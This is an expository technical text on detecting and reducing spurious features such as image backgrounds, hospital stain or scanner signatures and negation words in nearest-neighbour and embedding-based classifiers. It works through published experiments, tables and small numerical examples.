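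Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, did measure how well people performed alone. Half of the 26 participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Everyone judged 16 cases without help, then again with a classifier's prediction and an explanation. For half of the cases, the explanation showed how much each feature or word contributed to the prediction. For the other half, it showed the two nearest training examples, with their true labels and the classifier's predictions for them. The table gives accuracy in percent.

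| Task | No help | Contributions of features | Two neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1 | 60.6 | 71.1 |
| Profession | 60.0 | 64.4 | 71.2 |

The classifier was right in 62.5% of these cases, so people shown neighbors did better than either the classifier or people alone. They couldn't have done this just by copying the neighbors' true labels, which gives only 63% accuracy on income and 60% on professions. When the classifier was wrong, people shown neighbors were about as accurate as without help, whereas people shown feature contributions became less accurate. Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory because the sample was small.

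Chen and colleagues' participants mentioned particularly often whether the classifier had also mislabeled the two neighbors. If it had, they took this as a sign that it was unreliable on cases of that kind. The table shows how much depended on this clue, with counts for all 78 cases in which the classifier was wrong and people saw neighbors.

| Classifier's predictions for the two neighbors | Cases | Correct final answers |
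|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 20 (87%) |
| One wrong | 22 | 5 (23%) |
| Both right | 33 | 9 (27%) |

People corrected nearly all of the classifier's mistakes when it had mislabeled both neighbors, but only about a quarter of its other mistakes. The cases may also have differed in difficulty, so the classifier's errors on the neighbors may not explain the whole difference.

A classifier that relies on a spurious feature would seldom mislabel the neighbors a user checks. The mislabeled duck's nearest neighbors are landbirds in meadows, which such a classifier labels correctly because their background fits their class. If the classifier has also memorized its training data, as Sagawa and colleagues' networks had, a user who looks up two neighbors will almost always find that it labeled both correctly.

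## How to test for such neighbors and reduce them

A match between the query's background and its neighbors' backgrounds is informative only when compared with the base rate. In the Waterbirds training set, 1,057 of the 1,113 waterbirds (95%) have water behind them, so ten waterbirds picked at random would all be on water about 60% of the time. If a duck on a pond has ten nearest neighbors and all are waterbirds on water, that doesn't show that the encoder used the background.

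Suppose the duck in the meadow has twenty neighbors, all on land, and the fifteen landbirds among them outvote the five waterbirds. By the same comparison, the waterbirds are better evidence than the landbirds that the background affected the distances. In the training set, 95% of landbirds are on land, so fifteen random landbirds would all be on land 46% of the time. Only 5% of waterbirds are on land, so the chance that five random waterbirds would all be on land is about one in three million. Near-duplicate photographs would make such a coincidence more likely, but the background almost certainly affected the distances.

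That still doesn't show whether the background affects distance more than the bird does. Testing this requires comparing waterbirds on water (SO, same class but other background) with landbirds on land (OS, other class but same background). Raw counts are misleading here too, because the training set has 1,057 SO and 3,498 OS examples for this duck. If neither bird nor background affected distance, OS neighbors would still outnumber SO neighbors by 3.3 to 1.

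A fair comparison uses equal numbers of SO and OS examples, such as all 1,057 SO examples and a random 1,057 of the 3,498 OS examples. If bird and background affect distance equally, the 20 nearest will include about ten of each, and 15 or more OS examples would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. CRoMa, the margin that compares distances to the nearest SO and OS examples, also needs equal numbers, because the five nearest of 3,498 examples tend to be closer than the five nearest of 1,057.

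### Counting by source and barring a source

Counting neighbors this way requires a record of the confounder for every stored example. TCGA, a large American tissue collection, labels each slide with a source code, but *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* points out that each code stands for a combination of one institution and one cancer type. Two cancer types never share a code, so a count based on codes would find no OS neighbors, however strongly the hospital affected the embeddings. Researchers have to group the codes by institution before counting.

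Counting neighbors by medical center may miss matches caused by a shared scanner model. In Filiot and colleagues' map of Phikon-v2 embeddings, three Dutch centers with the same scanner model formed one cluster. A tumor patch from one of these centers may be close to a tumor patch from another because of the scanner, but in a count by center, the pair would look like evidence that the encoder recognizes tumors. Counting by scanner as well would reveal such pairs.

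Averages over a dataset can also hide the worst queries. On lymph node patches, Grisi and colleagues found a median CRoMa of 0.20 for both encoders, CONCH and Virchow2, but the margin was zero or negative for 22.5% of patches with CONCH and 12.9% with Virchow2. Sorting queries by margin shows which ones a person should inspect.

Another check is to exclude every training example from the query's own source and repeat the vote. The remaining examples all differ from the query in source, as in the all-diff setup from the compression experiments, so a match on source can't favor the wrong class. If the label changes, the source probably influenced the first vote.

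Barring training examples from the query's own source works only if each class comes from several sources. All 272 positive X-rays in the COVID-19 training set came from GitHub. Barring GitHub images would leave only negative images from NIH, so the classifier would label every GitHub patient negative, including those with COVID-19. Even with several sources per class, barring discards examples from the patient's own hospital, which may be the most relevant for legitimate reasons.

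A kNN classifier needs only one more search for this check. The closest equivalent for an ordinary network is to delete the neighbors and retrain, but the result is hard to interpret. When Yadav and Chaudhuri deleted each CIFAR-10 query's nearest neighbor and retrained, the network's loss on the query, a measure of its error, fell for about 70% of queries, although deleting useful evidence should have raised it. A changed prediction would also show only that the neighbor mattered to training, not which of its features did.

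### Editing the query

Editing tests a particular feature directly. One changes the feature in the query, leaves the rest alone and searches the same store again.

The duck in the meadow shows how this works. The store from the earlier example holds five waterbirds on land, thousands of landbirds on land and many waterbirds on water, with α = 1 for the bird and β = 2 for the background. We assume that covering part of the photograph sets the corresponding number in its embedding to zero. The table gives the squared distances from each version of the query and the vote with k = 20.

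| Query | Embedding | Waterbird on land | Landbird on land | Waterbird on water | Landbird on water | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | (1, −2) | 0 | 4 | 16 | 20 | landbird, 15 to 5 |
| Meadow covered | (1, 0) | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 | waterbird, 20 to 0 |
| Duck covered | (0, −2) | 1 | 1 | 17 | 17 | landbird, almost unanimous |

Covering the meadow makes all waterbirds equally close to the query, and the label is correct. If the duck is covered instead, the classifier still outputs "landbird", although the photograph no longer shows a bird. The two edits show that the encoder represents the duck, but the meadow determined the vote. If α and β were swapped, the unedited query would get the right label, and covering the meadow would not change it.

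With a real encoder, a gray rectangle is itself a visual feature and may bring in neighbors with large plain areas. It helps to try several replacements, such as blur or a different background, and to cover an equally large area elsewhere as a control. If the control changes the neighbors just as much, the first edit is weak evidence about the meadow. Cropping can also change more than the feature being tested, as with the basketball prediction, where removing the ball also removed some of the scene.

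To test for matching on compression, one can save the query image at several JPEG quality settings and search again with each copy. The picture looks almost the same each time, so a large change in the neighbors suggests that the search is matching compression rather than the subject. For a text query, one can delete one word at a time, but the test is informative only when the deletion leaves the correct label unchanged. Deleting "not" can change the label, so it should also change the neighbors.

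Adding a suspected feature to images is another way to test for it. Kauffmann and colleagues copied their truck photographs, put a logo on each copy and drew a two-dimensional map of the embeddings. With CLIP, the photographs with logos formed separate clusters from those without. With SimCLR, Barlow Twins and the network trained on labels, the logo made no obvious difference. Someone must already suspect the feature to make any of these edits.

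### When nobody suspects the feature

BiLRP divides the similarity between two images among pairs of their regions, and can reveal a feature nobody had thought of. It requires access to the network's internals and a person to inspect the results, but it doesn't require a record of sources.

BiLRP's results also need to be compared with a base rate. If the background fills 80% of both images and every pair of equally sized regions contributes equally, 64% of the similarity comes from pairs of background regions and only 4% from pairs of bird regions. A background share of 64% would then be unremarkable. BiLRP is also poorly suited to detecting traces left by compression or a camera, because they can be spread over the whole image.

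Showing neighbors from competing classes requires only the labels. In the 2023 bird study, this helped people notice wrong labels, although it also made them reject more correct ones. It may be particularly useful when the background is misleading. If the encoder emphasizes meadows, the nearest example from each species will probably stand in a meadow, so the reader has only the birds to compare. The reader can then notice a wrong label without learning that the meadow caused it.

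Nguyen and colleagues automated this comparison. They trained a second network to judge whether two images belong to the same class, and used it to compare the query with its nearest neighbor in each of the ten most probable classes. Multiplying the second network's scores by the original classifier's confidence raised accuracy on 200 bird species from 85.83% to 88.59%. With a weaker classifier, accuracy rose from 62.98% to 74.46%.

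For each training image, the second network learned from the nearest images of the same class and of other classes. If an encoder matches on background, the images in both sets will mostly share the training image's background, so the network has to tell the classes apart by something else. This might make it less dependent on backgrounds, but the gains were measured on ordinary test sets of birds, cars and dogs, which don't show whether it does.

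### Removing text detectors from CLIP

Once a check has identified a spurious feature, one remedy is to remove the parts of the encoder that respond to it. An image encoder such as CLIP contains feature maps, grids of numbers that each record where a certain pattern occurs in the image. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the maps in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text. They then trained truck classifiers on the altered encoder, with these accuracies in percent:

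| Maps removed | Original photographs | Logo on every photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| 1 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| 2 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
| 5 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| 10 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| 20 | 81.2 | 81.2 |

Removing a single map restored most of the lost accuracy, and removing five or ten restored all of it without lowering accuracy on the original photographs. With 20 maps removed, accuracy fell to 81.2% with or without the logo, barely better than the unaltered encoder's result with logos. A developer therefore needs test images with and without the feature to know when to stop removing maps. These results come from linear classifiers, and a kNN vote might respond differently.

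Kauffmann and colleagues recommend repairing the encoder because a repair to one classifier has to be repeated for every new task. That reason holds only if the feature is a nuisance in all of those tasks. Someone who sorts photographs of shop signs or product labels needs the feature maps that recognize text. Recognizing people is a nuisance when classifying fish photographs, but Kauffmann and colleagues note that it is useful for many other tasks.

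Removing the wrong feature would also help less in the fish example, because the self-supervised encoders emphasized the people and barely responded to the fish. In the two-number example, removing β helps only if α is large enough for the remaining embedding to separate the classes.

For the defect detectors, the spurious feature was fine image noise, and the remedy was to blur every image before comparing it. Blurring helped PatchCore too, raising its F1 score from 0.92 to 0.97 under the original conditions and from 0.85 to 0.96 after the change in resizing. Most of the real defects showed up at a medium level of detail, which blurring preserves, but it might remove finer defects, such as hairline cracks, along with the noise.

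### Recoloring slides and subtracting hospital averages

Stain normalization is the oldest remedy for differences between pathology laboratories. A common version estimates the colors of the two dyes in an image, calculates how much of each dye is in each pixel, and redraws the image using the dye colors of a reference slide. It needs no labels and leaves the encoder unchanged.

Normalization has limited benefits. In a 2024 study, Kömen and colleagues found that the hospital could still be identified from most encoders' embeddings after normalization, and that its signature was spread over several of the main directions in which embeddings vary. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) attributes such failures to effects of tissue processing and scanner hardware that recoloring can't remove. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*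 adds that normalization can fail when new slides look very different from the reference.

*Stain Consistency Learning* compares ten methods for outlining structures in tissue images and similarly finds little benefit from traditional stain normalization. Varying the stain colors during training helped significantly, as did adversarial training, which typically penalizes an encoder for retaining information about the source. Recoloring can also remove color differences that matter for the diagnosis.

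Another approach corrects the embeddings and leaves the images alone. The simplest correction subtracts each hospital's average embedding, which removes any constant offset between hospitals. But when hospitals differ in how many tumors they contribute, their averages also contain part of the difference between tumor and normal tissue.

In the two-number example, suppose tumors have a first coordinate of 1 and normal patches have −1. If 95% of hospital A's patches are tumors, its average is 0.9, and subtracting this moves its tumors to 0.1. If 5% of hospital B's patches are tumors, its average is −0.9, and subtracting this moves its tumors to 1.9 and its normal patches to −0.1. Hospital A's tumors are now much closer to hospital B's normal patches than to hospital B's tumors.

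ComBat, the correction that Carretero and colleagues tested on whole slides, adjusts both the average and the spread and is designed to preserve biological differences. It still lowered their robustness score by 0.63 points on average, with effects ranging from a gain of 7.84 points with CONCH on lymph node slides to a loss of 8.48 points with KEEP on breast cancer slides. Like any correction by hospital, it needs a record of where each slide came from.

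### Fine-tuning pathology encoders

Fine-tuning changes the encoder itself by training it further. In July 2026, Filiot and colleagues reported results for ten pathology encoders. The table gives their PathoROB index, the share of SO neighbors among all SO and OS neighbors, averaged over three datasets and for Camelyon alone. The last column gives kNN scores, in percent, from a benchmark with 16 classification datasets. Each cell shows the values before and after fine-tuning.

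| Encoder | Average index | Index on Camelyon | kNN score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.886 → 0.918 | 0.862 → 0.926 | 83.5 → 83.9 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 → 0.918 | 0.799 → 0.935 | 82.9 → 82.6 |
| H0-mini | 0.814 → 0.868 | 0.717 → 0.842 | 79.7 → 78.7 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.811 → 0.917 | 0.703 → 0.933 | 81.5 → 81.9 |
| AquaViT | 0.793 → 0.875 | 0.673 → 0.865 | 80.5 → 80.1 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 → 0.924 | 0.478 → 0.907 | 80.0 → 81.7 |
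| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.908 | 0.544 → 0.901 | 83.3 → 83.4 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 → 0.885 | 0.382 → 0.872 | 79.4 → 80.8 |
| Phikon | 0.476 → 0.630 | 0.011 → 0.244 | 75.7 → 76.1 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 → 0.806 | 0.019 → 0.702 | 74.0 → 77.7 |

The index rose for every encoder, while the kNN score rose for seven and fell for three, with an average gain of about 0.6 points. Filiot and colleagues describe the change in performance as a 43% improvement with no observed trade-off, but that percentage refers to the encoders' ranks. The average score on slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. Even after fine-tuning, three quarters of Phikon's SO and OS neighbors on Camelyon matched the query on the hospital and not on the tissue.

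They don't describe their recipe, so other researchers can't apply it to their own encoders. The November 2026 paper on contrastive fine-tuning does fully describe its method, SPECTRA. The method trains on 50 slides of nearly the same tissue, one for every combination of ten stains and five scanners. The researchers kept another 41 slides, each with a new stain or scanner, for testing. At each training step, the method picks two of the 50 slides and takes patches from the same 900 locations on both. For each patch from one slide, the encoder learns to find the patch from the same location among the 900 from the other.

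All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so neither can help identify the right one. In the two-number example, let α stand for the tissue and β for the stain and scanner. After scaling to length 1, the matching patch's similarity to the query exceeds that of a patch with different tissue by

2α² / (α² + β²)

With α = 1 and β = 2, this lead is 0.4. With β = 0 it is 2, so training favors a smaller β.

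SPECTRA raised the average PathoROB index for all seven encoders tested, by 0.048 to 0.366, and the kNN score for six. The index gains are somewhat overstated, because the researchers also used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. After SPECTRA was applied, predicted probabilities matched actual frequencies less well for four encoders.

The clearest decline was on TCGA-uniform, a set of patches from TCGA, where scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5.0 points. The encoders may have stopped using the hospital as a shortcut, in which case the earlier scores were too high, or they may have lost information about the tissue. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. There is some reason to worry about lost tissue information, because patches with different stains came from adjacent slices, so the encoders learned to ignore any real differences between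 those slices along with the dyes.

This kind of training removes only the differences in its pairs. SPECTRA's slides vary in stain and scanner but come from a single institution, so unrecorded differences in how hospitals select patients or preserve tissue could remain. The fine-tuned encoder would also be worse for finding badly stained slides, because stain is then the labeled concept.

### Edited sentences

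For text, one remedy is counterfactual augmentation, which adds a slightly edited copy of each training example with a different label. A color word that appears in both versions now occurs once with each label, so it no longer helps predict the label. The words that the editors changed appear in only one version, so they can still help predict it.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 entailments and 1,000 contradictions, with "not" in 20% of each. Editors turn every entailment into a contradiction, inserting "not" in half of the sentences that lack it, so 600 of the 1,000 new contradictions contain the word. If turning the original contradictions into entailments leaves the frequency of "not" at 20%, the original and edited examples together include 800 contradictions and 400 entailments with "not". A sentence with "not" is now a contradiction 67% of the time, compared with 50% before the edits.

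This would explain what happened to Rajani and colleagues' classifier, which stopped relying on colors but then matched sentences on "not". Counting how often each word occurs with each label, before and after the edits, would reveal the new cue. Editors could then add entailments that contain "not" until the word is equally common with both labels. They would have to be paid for the extra writing, and balancing the word would be wrong for a task such as detecting negation, where "not" is part of what the label means. Word counts also can't reveal a cue that isn't a word, such as edited sentences being slightly longer than the originals.
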